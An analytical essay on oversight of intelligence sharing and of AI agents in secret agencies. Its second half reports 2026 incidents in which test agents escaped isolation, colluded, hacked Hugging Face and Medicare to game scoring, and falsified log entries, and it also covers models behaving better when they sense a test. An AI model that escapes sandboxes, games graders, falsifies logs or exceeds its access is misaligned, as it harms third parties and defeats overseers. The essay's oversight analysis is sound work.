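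The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in 2021, in the judgment that condemned Britain's bulk interception. It found by 12 votes to 5 that the British rules for requesting intercepts from foreign services did not violate the right to privacy (European Court of Human Rights' *UK surveillance regime* (2021)). In *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion*, four of the dissenting judges objected only to this part of the judgment (Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues (2021)). By then, Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 required agencies to have a warrant before asking a foreign partner to intercept the communications of anyone they believed to be in Britain.

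The agencies usually reply to critics that their own policy forbids them to ask a partner for anything that would be unlawful at home. Two overseers tested this claim for Britain. One of them, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, obtained lists of everyone in Britain, and every British national abroad, whom GCHQ had monitored through the American program. It also obtained the search terms, the warrants, the agreements with the Americans, and some finished reports that it had picked itself. In July 2013 the committee concluded that the allegation that GCHQ had circumvented British law was "unfounded", and that a minister had signed a warrant in every case where GCHQ had sought information from the United States.

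Sir Anthony May, who then oversaw interception, also concluded that the agencies were not using American material to get around British law. But he added that reviewing such arrangements "may not be within my statutory remit".

This is fairly good evidence about GCHQ's requests, although the committee had to trust that GCHQ's lists were complete. It is much weaker evidence about what the NSA might send without being asked.

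### Canadian records sent abroad

Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) collects some Canadians' metadata while intercepting foreign communications, and it must disguise details that identify Canadians before sharing this data. In 2013 CSE discovered that it had sent some metadata to its Five Eyes partners with those details still readable, and early the next year it stopped sharing that kind of data. The public found out in January 2016, according to Global News' *Watchdog says electronic spy agency shared info about Canadians*.

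Jean-Pierre Plouffe, the commissioner who oversaw CSE, concluded that the agency had violated the National Defence Act and therefore the Privacy Act, infotel.ca reported. He was the first commissioner to find the agency in breach of the law, according to the Office of the CSE Commissioner's *Annual Report 2015–2016* (2016). The defence minister blamed technical faults in the software that disguised identities, Just Security reported.

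As in the NSA cases, the agency found the fault itself and the system had done something its operators did not expect, but this time the records were abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could lock the NSA out of its own database, whereas Plouffe had no power to inspect what four other countries had done with the Canadian data. The Office of the CSE Commissioner's *Highlights of Reports Submitted to the Minister in 2016–2017* explains that the statute contained no explicit limits on sharing with foreign bodies, so Plouffe had little to enforce.

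The Five Eyes partners also promise to respect the privacy of each other's citizens. But the Office of the CSE Commissioner's *Highlights of Reports Submitted to the Minister in 2015–2016* adds that, in exceptional circumstances, a partner may collect and report on information about a Canadian if its national interest requires it. Canada does the same, and the Office's *Overview of 2016–2017 Findings and Recommendations* mentions a review of cases in which CSE had to collect information on people from the other Five Eyes countries. These exceptions make the promise weaker than a ban, though they don't prove that agencies are evading oversight.

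CSE has also described a safer way to share, in which partners access data through predefined queries that CSE checks against its own legal and policy requirements, instead of receiving copies (CSE's *Sharing metadata with the Five Eyes cryptologic community*). The data stays in Canada, where a Canadian overseer could examine the searches.

### German antennas and American search terms

In 2004 the United States handed its satellite listening station at Bad Aibling, in Bavaria, to Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. In return, the BND searched the traffic for selectors, such as phone numbers and email addresses, that the NSA supplied, and passed on the results. By 2013 the NSA had supplied about 690,000 phone numbers and 7.8 million internet selectors, according to the specialist blog Electrospaces, which summarized the official investigation in *New details about the selectors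 NSA provided to BND* (2015). The number of internet targets was smaller, because one email address could appear in up to 20 encodings.

The BND was not allowed to collect Germans' communications, so it checked the selectors, at first by hand and from 2008 with filtering software. The filter caught selectors with obvious signs, such as an address ending in .de or Germany's telephone code. A German's Hotmail address usually got through unless someone at the BND happened to notice. About 250 selectors linked to Germans were active for some time, and nobody knows whether they produced any intercepts.

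The filter also let through most selectors for other European governments until late 2013, when the Snowden leaks prompted the BND to search its own lists. Kurt Graulich, a former federal judge, examined 39,082 selectors that the BND had rejected. After he grouped different encodings of the same address or number, 62 percent of the addresses and numbers belonged to government agencies in EU countries. Most of the European government email addresses had been active for more than 100 days before the BND blocked them.

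Graulich called this a severe breach of the 2002 agreement behind the project, which allowed European targets on only a few topics. The BND could not have judged most selectors properly even if it had tried, because only NSA staff could see the reasons for the internet selectors. The BND stopped using the internet selectors in May 2015.

The damage may have been smaller than you would expect from these numbers. The station listened to satellite links from places such as Afghanistan and Africa, so it would have caught few of the European officials' everyday messages. Germany's parliamentary control panel, the PKGr, recorded that the BND had also used selectors of its own connected to EU and NATO states, so the BND was not simply the NSA's victim.

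### When a partner's secrecy binds a parliament

A German parliamentary inquiry asked to see the lists of rejected selectors. The government consulted the United States, which replied that the inquiry was an "external observer" and that the agreement did not allow Germany to show it the lists. The government then let Graulich read them instead, and he wrote one public report and two secret ones.

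Opposition parties went to court over the lists and lost. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that the inquiry's right to evidence covered the lists and that hiring Graulich had not satisfied it, but gave more weight to Germany's need for foreign intelligence (*In the particular case of NSA selector lists*, 2016). It noted that the United States had already taken steps and had announced further consequences if Germany handed over the lists.

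The judges did not think the project had escaped oversight, because the government had described the filters and disclosed how many selectors the BND rejected. Konstantin von Notz, a Green member of the inquiry, told DW that much of the BND's illegal conduct would remain hidden. The G 10 committee, another German oversight body, had also asked the court for the list, but its request failed on technical grounds (Associated Press' *Top German court rejects lawmakers' request for NSA targets* (2016)).

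The court's argument is reasonable, since losing American warnings could lead to deaths. But it lets a foreign government limit what a parliament learns by threatening to share less. In its 2020 ruling on the BND, the same court required Germany to ensure that originator control does not obstruct its new independent overseers.

Such threats can make governments cautious even when they aren't about oversight. CIPS's *5 Myths About the Five Eyes* (2026), a Canadian commentary, says Canada was threatened with removal from the alliance in 2025 because it would not give in to President Trump's tariffs.

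### Sharing a model instead of the data

None of these cases involved machine learning, and investigators could count what had crossed the border or what the BND had searched for. AI could make that much harder. Suppose GCHQ trains a model on millions of intercepted messages to recognize people smugglers, then gives a copy to its Australian counterpart. The transfer would be recorded as one file, with no messages or names listed. But the model would contain patterns learned from those messages, and perhaps pieces of the messages themselves. In 2021, researchers published a method for extracting names, phone numbers and email addresses that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had memorized from its training data.

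In a trial in England in April 2023, British, American and Australian forces exchanged AI models that detected military targets, and retrained some while drones were in flight. Sharing a model trained on private messages would raise harder questions about oversight.

The existing rules do not fit such a model well. The British rule on requests covers "unanalysed intercepted communications", and neither a trained model nor its advice to watch a particular phone is a communication. The groups that sued GCHQ had limited their complaint to material identifiable on its face as intercept, so the 2015 ruling would not settle the matter. The requirement to protect foreign material also covers analyzed communications, so it might apply to some of what a model produces.

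Mistakes would also be harder to undo if agencies shared trained models. CSE could stop sending the faulty metadata and ask its partners to delete what they had. But deleting the original records would not remove what a model had learned from them, and each partner might have built new models on top of it. If the NSA gave the BND a model instead of a list of selectors, a future investigator like Graulich would have no rejected entries to count. The NSA could also invoke originator control to stop German inspectors from testing the model.

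Shared AI agents would add another problem, because they could avoid a country's rules without any official deciding to do so. For example, an agent might be able to search both British and American databases, each with rules that mainly protect that country's own residents or citizens. If a search needed a lawyer's approval in only one database, the agent might use the other. Each country's log could then show only lawful searches. A ban on "deliberate circumvention" would be hard to apply because it assumes that somebody intended to get around the law.

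Agencies could program the agent to follow the stricter of the two countries' rules for every search. That would make it slower and less useful, and someone would have to decide which rule is stricter when one protects people by nationality and the other by location.

### What overseers may tell each other

Overseers have tried to track data shared between countries by working together. The Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council brings together independent review bodies from all five countries. Its members include Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office and the inspector general for the US intelligence agencies, but no legislative committees.

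Members of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council compared how they oversee AI at their October 2025 meeting in London. Australia's inspector general described an inquiry into how the country's agencies use AI, and British and Australian overseers presented a joint case study on the legal frameworks for sharing information overseas, according to the council.

The Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (2024) acknowledged in its original charter, which was not legally binding, that what members could tell each other might depend on agreements between the intelligence agencies. The agencies could therefore influence how much their overseers learned from one another. The council adopted a new charter after a meeting in London, but a charter cannot override national secrecy laws.

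Secrecy laws have also limited cooperation between European overseers. In November 2018 the review bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland published a joint statement after each had examined how its own services exchanged data on foreign fighters. They had compared methods, but the laws kept them from comparing the classified data itself. They proposed relaxing secrecy between overseers for information that their services had already exchanged. This seems a modest request, because the foreign service would already have the information.

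Intelligence sharing may also be spreading faster than cooperation between overseers. Wark's *Beyond the Five Eyes* describes Canada's recent effort to sign security agreements with more countries, partly to depend less on the United States. The new partners' overseers are not on the Five Eyes oversight council, so Canada's reviewers would need separate arrangements with each.

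## Would secrecy hide an AI system that departs from its instructions?

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows whether any of their AI systems has departed from its instructions. AI companies had many such cases in 2026 and published enough about some to show who noticed them and how. In the three best-documented cases, a clue from outside the team running the system helped people notice the problem, either a victim's alarm or news of another company's failure. Secrecy would remove many of those clues. An agency would still have whatever records it kept of the system's actions. The companies found most of the answers in their own records once somebody had a reason to read them.

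### The double black box

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes AI in secret agencies as one black box inside another. Engineers call a system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but not how it works. Deeks applies the term to national security decisions, which classification hides from the public and which Congress and the courts check only weakly. An AI system adds a second black box inside the first, because the officials who use it, and often the programmers who built it, cannot tell why it reached a particular result.

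Deeks argues that using AI in secret operations makes every part of an overseer's job harder. To decide whether an operation was lawful, a committee would also have to find out whether the software complied with the law. To decide whether it was wise, the committee would need to know how accurate the software's predictions were. If the operation went wrong, it might be unclear whether to blame an official or an algorithm. Officials who already keep the reasons for their decisions secret from the public might be unable to explain them even in private.

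Deeks worries that secrecy "can facilitate sloppiness, group think" and other bad habits, which outsiders with different jobs help to correct. She does not assume that officials act in bad faith. Patel (2025), reviewing the book in which Deeks develops this argument, thinks the book amply demonstrates it.

The image makes today's AI agents sound more opaque than they are. Many of them write out their reasoning as they work, and investigators read much of it in 2026, though the written reasons may not be the real ones. But secrecy makes an opaque model more dangerous. A company's chatbot may be just as hard to understand as an agency's, but millions of people use it, and some complain in public when it does something strange. An agency's model might have a few hundred users, none of whom could legally complain in public.

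### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as AI agents, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in test environments that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents looked for ways to fool the software that scored them. They got onto the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

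*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to learn how the scoring worked. The three investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

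Hugging Face noticed the attack before the company whose AI agents carried it out did. A language model that Hugging Face uses to sort its security alerts helped it spot the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack that AI agents had run from start to finish, but Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

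On July 19 a security tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its systems. While investigating, its staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored elsewhere. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already canceled some in response to the attack (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). On July 21 OpenAI announced that it was responsible for the attack.

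OpenAI could have acted sooner. According to its technical report, an internal team saw an agent using a forbidden message board and reaching the internet around May 26, more than six weeks before the attack. On June 27 an alert led responders to similar activity, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5 they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They shut that deployment down, made fixes, and resumed hacking tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the agents' messages to each other meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

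An agent that took over a server on an agency's classified network might well trigger security alerts too, and the people on call might also decide that it was only a test. The agency would find it much harder to compare evidence with the victim. If the Portuguese accounting firm in the earlier example noticed the CIA's agent, it would not know whom to call, and no CIA officer would call to ask it to change its passwords. If the victim were another American agency, one call on a secure line might be enough to share what each had seen.

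OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 23 the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three break-ins at real organizations, the earliest in April. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, machines that Anthropic believed were offline had internet access, and the instructions told the models that they had none. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and it ran on 15 real computers.

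The library's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

An agency could run the same search if it stored records of what its AI agents did. Anthropic had held some of these records for three months and found the break-ins within a day of looking, but it had no reason to look until a rival's public confession. The companies' reports may also have prompted intelligence agencies to run searches that nobody outside has heard about. But an agency that found something would probably classify it, so other agencies might never get the kind of warning that Anthropic got.

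News of the third case took the longest to reach the victim. On June 19 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach in August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack.

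On September 10, nearly twelve weeks after the breach, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the flaw on September 15 and rated the incident "low" impact. Australia's electronic spy agency, which also helps protect government networks, heard about it that evening, and the prime minister's office four days later (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

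Inside a secret agency, this kind of discovery would depend on the agency reviewing its own old records and reporting itself. The public knows the detailed timeline of the Medicare breach because a senator asked for documents and a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and texts. In one message, a Services Australia official planned to get OpenAI to agree not to publish anything "without mutual agreement". His agency pays benefits and has little reason for secrecy, but it still wanted to control the news. An official at an intelligence agency could have classified the incident.

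### What would reveal each kind of drift?

Secrecy probably hides ordinary mistakes least. The Anthropic break-ins began with a mistaken belief about internet access, and Anthropic concedes that checking the connections before the tests would have helped expose it. Agency staff can check a classified network's settings just as well, and their managers usually want such faults fixed.

Secrecy removes complaints from people affected by a mistake and the chance that an outside researcher will discover it by accident. Agencies can still use internal tests, counts and audits, through which the NSA found many of its errors, sometimes years late. But these checks can miss whatever the software doesn't log, such as the FBI's uncounted searches.

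Misalignment would show up as behavior that the task doesn't call for. The imaginary agent that studies smuggling might open files it has no right to see, or produce results that look too good. Someone whose computer it entered might report the intrusion, or outside testers might find the same fault in the commercial version of the model. But in a secret agency, reports from victims would be useless for most work abroad, and outsiders could not test the agency's own version.

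Losing the victims as a source of clues may matter less than expected. Of the four victims above whose reactions are public, only Hugging Face noticed the intruder without help. The most important outside clues were the companies' announcements of their own failures, which gave other people a reason to search.

The remaining evidence is the record of what the agent did, but the Hugging Face case raises doubts about how far overseers can trust it. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts, each the stored record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and found that agents had falsified entries in more than 7 percent of them. The agents wrongly expected the scoring software to read their records and fail them for cheating. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. They saw no successful attempt to rewrite the stored originals afterward,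 but could not rule it out. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

AI systems, like people, can sometimes evade monitoring. An audit trail is the main evidence an overseer would have inside a classified network, so even a clumsy attempt to falsify one is a serious warning. Such attempts are also a reason to ask whether an agent can write to its own log.

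Abuse would leave the fewest technical traces, because an AI system carrying out an abusive order is doing what its operator asked and would set off no alarm. The evidence would be the order itself, the choice of targets, or an insider's account. Secrecy already keeps orders and targets from the public, and AI staffing would leave fewer insiders, which is the worry behind the argument about AI-enabled coups.

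AI does help oversight in one respect, because an AI agent needs instructions that a computer can read, whereas a director in the 1960s could order something improper with a nod. If the agency keeps those instructions, an inspector can read them too. But the people giving abusive orders may control what the agency keeps, and they have the most reason to delete the instructions.

We can learn little from the companies' incidents about how anyone would discover abuse, since neither company wanted its models to attack strangers. But the incidents do suggest how to tell abuse from misalignment. METR and Redwood Research asked what instructions the agents had received, and found agents reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. An agency head caught searching a senator's phone records could claim that an AI agent had done it without being told to. Without the instructions and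 the agent's reasoning, an overseer might be unable to disprove this.

### How often do AI agents misbehave?

The counts vary greatly with the setting. At Anthropic, six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor measure of how often Claude breaks in when it has the chance, because nobody has published how many of those runs had a working internet connection.

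OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and about 1,200 of them ended up on the message board. More than half of those then joined the attack. So serious misbehavior was uncommon overall but very common among the agents that had found each other.

This affects what random checks would find. If OpenAI had launched, say, 30,000 agents, a random sample of 100 transcripts would have included about four from the message board, and carefully reading one of them could have exposed the whole affair. The same check at Anthropic would almost certainly have missed all six runs.

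Most incidents are probably still unknown. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Information Age reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. The company was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records, with AI models doing much of the reading. Simulations such as AISI's out-of-scope test give much higher rates, but researchers designed them to provoke the behavior.

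Models also behave differently when they recognize a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a task. New training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognizing the test. Newer models have replaced o3, but anyone who inspects an AI system by testing it still faces this problem.

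In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model made the opposite error and mistook the real world for a test. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The older Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued anyway, while a newer research model stopped when it realized its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases.

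An intelligence agency could face both errors. A model might behave well for an inspector and worse in the field, or it might mistake a foreign hospital's computers for part of an exercise. Unlike most testers, agencies could use files from real past operations to build tests that a model would find harder to recognize as fake.

### The case that AI makes oversight easier

A defender of the agencies could argue that a classified network is a better place to catch a wayward AI system than a company's laboratory. Presidential rules from the early 2010s already require American agencies to monitor what people do on classified networks, and everyone there has passed a background check. An AI agent should be easier to watch than an officer because it works entirely on computers the agency can monitor, while an officer can memorize a document or talk to someone in a parking lot.

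This monitoring has a mixed record with people. Edward Snowden copied his documents after the first of these rules took effect. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, shared secrets in an online chat group for more than a year before his arrest in 2023. An Air Force investigation found that some of his colleagues had seen suspicious behavior and not fully reported it. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake on June 27, when they understood the alert but let the test continue. Better alarms would not have fixed either case, because staff had already noticed the warning signs.

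The better argument is that people can record, replay and test machine work in ways they can't with human work. No investigator can read what a CIA officer was thinking when he exceeded his orders, but METR and Redwood Research read what some of OpenAI's agents wrote to themselves as they decided to join the attack. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first had to find a model that would process the attacker's commands, because the commercial ones refused.

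These are real achievements, but the investigators acknowledged the limits of their work. Three people had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also could not question the main model behind the attack, or use replay on it, a method with no human equivalent, because OpenAI had cut off access to the model for safety reasons.

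Their access also depended on OpenAI. They and the company agreed on a scope that excluded how well its safeguards and its own investigation had worked, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that they had tried not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. Legislators who bargain with agencies for access are in a similar position, though the law gives them more power.

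Defenders can also say that the public incidents happened in poorly contained systems. Both companies had switched off safeguards to measure what their models could do, and both say the protections on their public products would have detected or blocked the behavior. Agencies keep classified networks separate from the internet, so an analyst's AI assistant could not easily reach a foreign website.

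This is a good reason not to apply the companies' experience to office assistants, but a weaker one for offensive hacking, where an agent needs internet access and a model that does not refuse to attack. Isolation also doesn't keep an agent out of forbidden files on the same network. Much of the trouble at OpenAI happened on its own internal systems, which the agents took over without needing to leave them.

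Much of this case therefore rests on evidence from companies. Stored records let them find break-ins quickly once they looked, and outsiders could check part of their accounts. The claim that agencies would do as well rests on analogy, because no agency has published what its AI systems store or who reads it. The fear that an agency's AI agents would behave like OpenAI's also rests on analogy, from hacking tests to intelligence work. The evidence is weakest on whether agency officials who found a problem would promptly tell an overseer. The NSA reported its own violations to the court, but often late.

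The companies have improved since the summer. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, which had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). The warning came about a week after Albanese publicly criticized the delay over Medicare. A congressional committee could put the same pressure on an agency in private, but only if someone told it about the first breach.

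## What would let overseers see inside an AI-staffed agency?

Several bills before Congress in late 2026 would give overseers more information about AI in the intelligence agencies. Most would make agencies describe their systems, but few would let anyone outside the agencies check the descriptions. None had become law by early December.

### Technologists on the overseers' side

Overseers need staff who understand an AI system well enough to notice what officials leave out of a briefing. Technologists with security clearances could read test results for a committee or a court and say when an official's account doesn't make sense. Such help might have shortened the phone-record case, in which the NSA misdescribed its alert list to judges for more than two years. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended strengthening the Privacy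 and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's ability to oversee AI, but the board has since lost most of its members.

In 1997 the Senate Intelligence Committee formed a Technical Advisory Group of outside scientists, who warned that the NSA was struggling to keep up with digital communications. The group advised the committee but did not inspect systems day to day.

The main objection to overseers hiring their own AI advisers is practical, because good AI engineers earn far more at companies, and an engineer hired from a supplier may have to judge a former employer's model. The Senate Intelligence Committee now wants faster clearances or one-time briefings for leading AI vendors and researchers, so that they can help counter foreign threats. It could use the same procedure to recruit its own advisers. Instead, the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026)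 would create a fellowship that sends intelligence employees to technology companies and back, which would add expertise to the agencies rather than the committee.

### Access to systems and logs

Inspectors who can search an agency's computers, as the Dutch review committee can, don't have to rely on officials to select records for them. The closest American example was the Senate committee's investigation of the CIA's interrogation program. From 2009 its staff worked in a building the CIA provided, on a dedicated network, with more than six million pages of records. They used the records to argue that the CIA had repeatedly misled Congress and the White House about what the interrogations achieved. The CIA disputed parts of this account.

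The CIA also kept control of the network. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said in 2014 that the CIA had removed hundreds of documents after giving her staff access to them. That year the CIA's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly entered the part of the network reserved for her staff, and the director apologized. These incidents strengthen the case for giving overseers copies of logs that the agency can't edit.

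The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could do some of this work. The Senate committee's report on S. 4615 orders a GAO audit of how intelligence agencies support the vetting of Chinese students' visa applications. The committee could order a similar audit of AI agents, although intelligence agencies have long resisted GAO reviews. The report also shares GAO's concern that the director of national intelligence's data on security clearances has serious reliability problems. If agencies can't reliably count clearance investigations, overseers should be cautious about the agencies' counts of what AI systems did.

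### Independent tests

Tests can add to records of what an AI system has done by showing what it might do. Testers from outside the agency's chain of command could give its AI agent a task in a copy of the classified network, make breaking a rule the easiest way to succeed, and see whether the agent breaks it. Such tests could reveal misalignment that officials can't report because they don't know about it.

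The Pentagon has had an independent testing office since 1983, when Congress worried that the services judged their own weapons too generously. The office tests major weapons under realistic conditions, including secret ones, and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. It shows that secret programs can be tested independently, but also that such an office is easy to weaken, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025.

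Under S. 4615, the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would give outside researchers a subsidized place to test commercial models for security flaws, with the vendors' consent. The researchers could publish their findings unless that would reveal classified or proprietary information. A flaw they found might also exist in the version an agency uses, but they would not see that version, its instructions, or the databases it can search. The bill would also direct the center to draw on resources from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

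Testers would still face two difficulties. Models sometimes behave better when they recognize a test, and realistic tests need details of real operations, which agencies guard most closely.

### A classified register

A classified register of every AI system an agency uses would let committees ask about systems they might otherwise never hear of. It would list each system's purpose, model version, supplier, and the data it can reach. Part of this exists, because guidance under an earlier intelligence law covers inventories of AI uses inside the agencies. Section 705 of S. 4615 would build on those inventories by requiring the director of national intelligence to send the committees a classified report every 180 days on "novel" uses that any agency is considering for the following year. A use would count as novel if it was missing from the agency's inventory, broke a restriction in the inventory,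 or met the executive branch's definition of high-impact.

The committees would probably learn more from this provision than from any of the other AI provisions. The reports would have to describe risks and safeguards, the tests an agency had run, and the tests it still needed but might not be able to pay for. But an agency could think of a new use soon after one report and start it before the next. The executive branch could also narrow its definition of "high-impact". And because the reports would cover plans, they would not show the committees what a system did after it went into service.

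Senator Adam Schiff's bill S. 4402 would require a report on AI access to raw surveillance data, a narrower and perhaps more useful disclosure. An assistant that summarizes raw intercepts could affect Americans' privacy more than most novel systems, even if it had been in the inventory for years.

Civilian agencies have tried public registers of their AI systems, but in 2023 GAO found that 15 of the 20 agency inventories it checked were incomplete or inaccurate. A register of secret systems would also help a foreign spy who stole it choose which ones to attack. Theft is a real risk, since hackers linked to China stole the records of about 21.5 million people from the government's personnel office in a breach discovered in 2015. Overseers could reduce the risk by keeping the register inside the agencies' secure buildings and inspecting it there.

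### Compulsory incident reports

Agencies must already tell the committees about illegal activities and significant failures, but officials decide what qualifies. A stricter rule would define an incident by what the AI system did, such as opening records without authorization, and set a deadline for reporting it. The FISC already requires the government to report violations. The NSA's reports were often late, but without them the judges might never have learned about the alert list.

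S. 4615 would not go this far. It would give the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer 180 days to set up a way to track "compromises to the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of AI systems. Like NSPM-11's definition of an incident, that wording would not clearly cover an agent that reads forbidden files without malfunctioning. The committees would not automatically receive the results.

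The same bill would ban AI models that have generated child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images, and would require an agency head who waived the ban to notify the committees within seven days. Congress could set the same deadline for reporting AI agents that exceed their authority.

The House's defense bill would create a Pentagon-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The program could cover the NSA but not the CIA.

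Committees could receive more of these incident reports than they can review, as they could with notices of covert break-ins, so a rule might require quick notice of serious acts and only a yearly total of the rest. Staff may also hide incidents if reporting them leads to punishment, so protecting the people who report might matter as much as the deadline.

### What else the bills would do

Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, said S. 4615 "enhances support to and oversight of" the agencies' use of AI (JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*). Wyden, who voted against it, called it "a dramatic retreat" from years of oversight, mainly because the Senate would stop confirming some senior officials. Each description fits parts of the bill.

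Besides the reports on novel uses, the strongest oversight provisions concern lethal targeting. The director of national intelligence would have 90 days to review every process in which AI helps inform such targeting, and 180 days to report on the tools, how much autonomy they have, and whether a person must check their output. Agencies would have to label AI-assisted targeting intelligence with the model used and the task it did, which would help an inspector trace a mistake. For other intelligence, officials would only have to examine whether to identify AI-generated material.

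The bill's rules on AI agents are less firm than they look. The director would have a year to review how agents get access to data, including whether each action can be traced to a cleared person. The director would issue guidance only after that review, and the bill requires the director only to "consider" logging what agents do, monitoring them for unexpected behavior, and making their actions reversible. Until the review ended, departments outside the intelligence community could not use the community's information in AI agents, but the CIA and NSA could keep using their own AI agents.

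Most of the remaining AI provisions concern foreign threats. They include a three-year pilot program for sharing intelligence with AI companies, assessments of AI exports, and research on how hostile AI systems might interact with American ones. One research project would be of some use to overseers. It would study how the agencies' own AI could accidentally worsen a crisis, and the committees would get a briefing on the results.

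The House Intelligence Committee's bill leans further toward adoption. According to the committee's summary, it would pay for more use of advanced AI models, designate a chief AI officer to coordinate the agencies, and expand the NSA's AI security center. The chief AI officer could help overseers by giving them one official to question, but the money would mainly speed up adoption. The bill would also give the intelligence agencies' inspector general law enforcement powers to investigate fraud, waste and mismanagement, which might help if a contractor lied about an AI system.

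| Bill | What it would tell overseers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate intelligence bill (S. 4615) | Planned novel uses of AI, and its role in lethal targeting | On the Senate calendar since May |
| House intelligence bill | More about spending, but little about what AI systems do | Approved by the committee in July |
| House defense bill | Possibly AI incidents at the Pentagon | Passed by the House in July, now in talks with the Senate |
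| Schiff's S. 4402 | Which AI has access to raw surveillance data | No sign of a vote |
| House extension of Section 702 | Results of monthly reviews of FBI searches for Americans, if shared | Blocked in the Senate in June |
| Massie's H.R. 8470 | Warrant applications, seen only by judges | In the House Judiciary Committee since April |

The two intelligence bills probably depend on the defense bill, because Congress has often passed them as part of it. In early December negotiators were close to finishing, and leaders were considering combining the defense bill with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Negotiators can still drop or rewrite any AI provision. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3 will have to start again.

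### Approval by a person or a judge

Another approach is to require a person's approval before an AI system takes certain actions, such as searching for an American, entering a computer in an allied country, or deleting a log. Software would block the action until someone approved it. This would keep AI agents from making these decisions without anyone knowing, and overseers would have a named person to question.

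Human approval can be a weak check. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name that Lavender suggested, and in the UK AI Security Institute's tests GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automatic reply as permission. Approval seems to have worked better at the FBI, where large batches of searches became much rarer after the bureau required a lawyer to approve them, though other changes may have contributed. The House's extension of Section 702 would require FBI lawyers, instead of supervisors, to approve searches for Americans, with monthly reviews by the director of national intelligence's office (Banner and Backbone).

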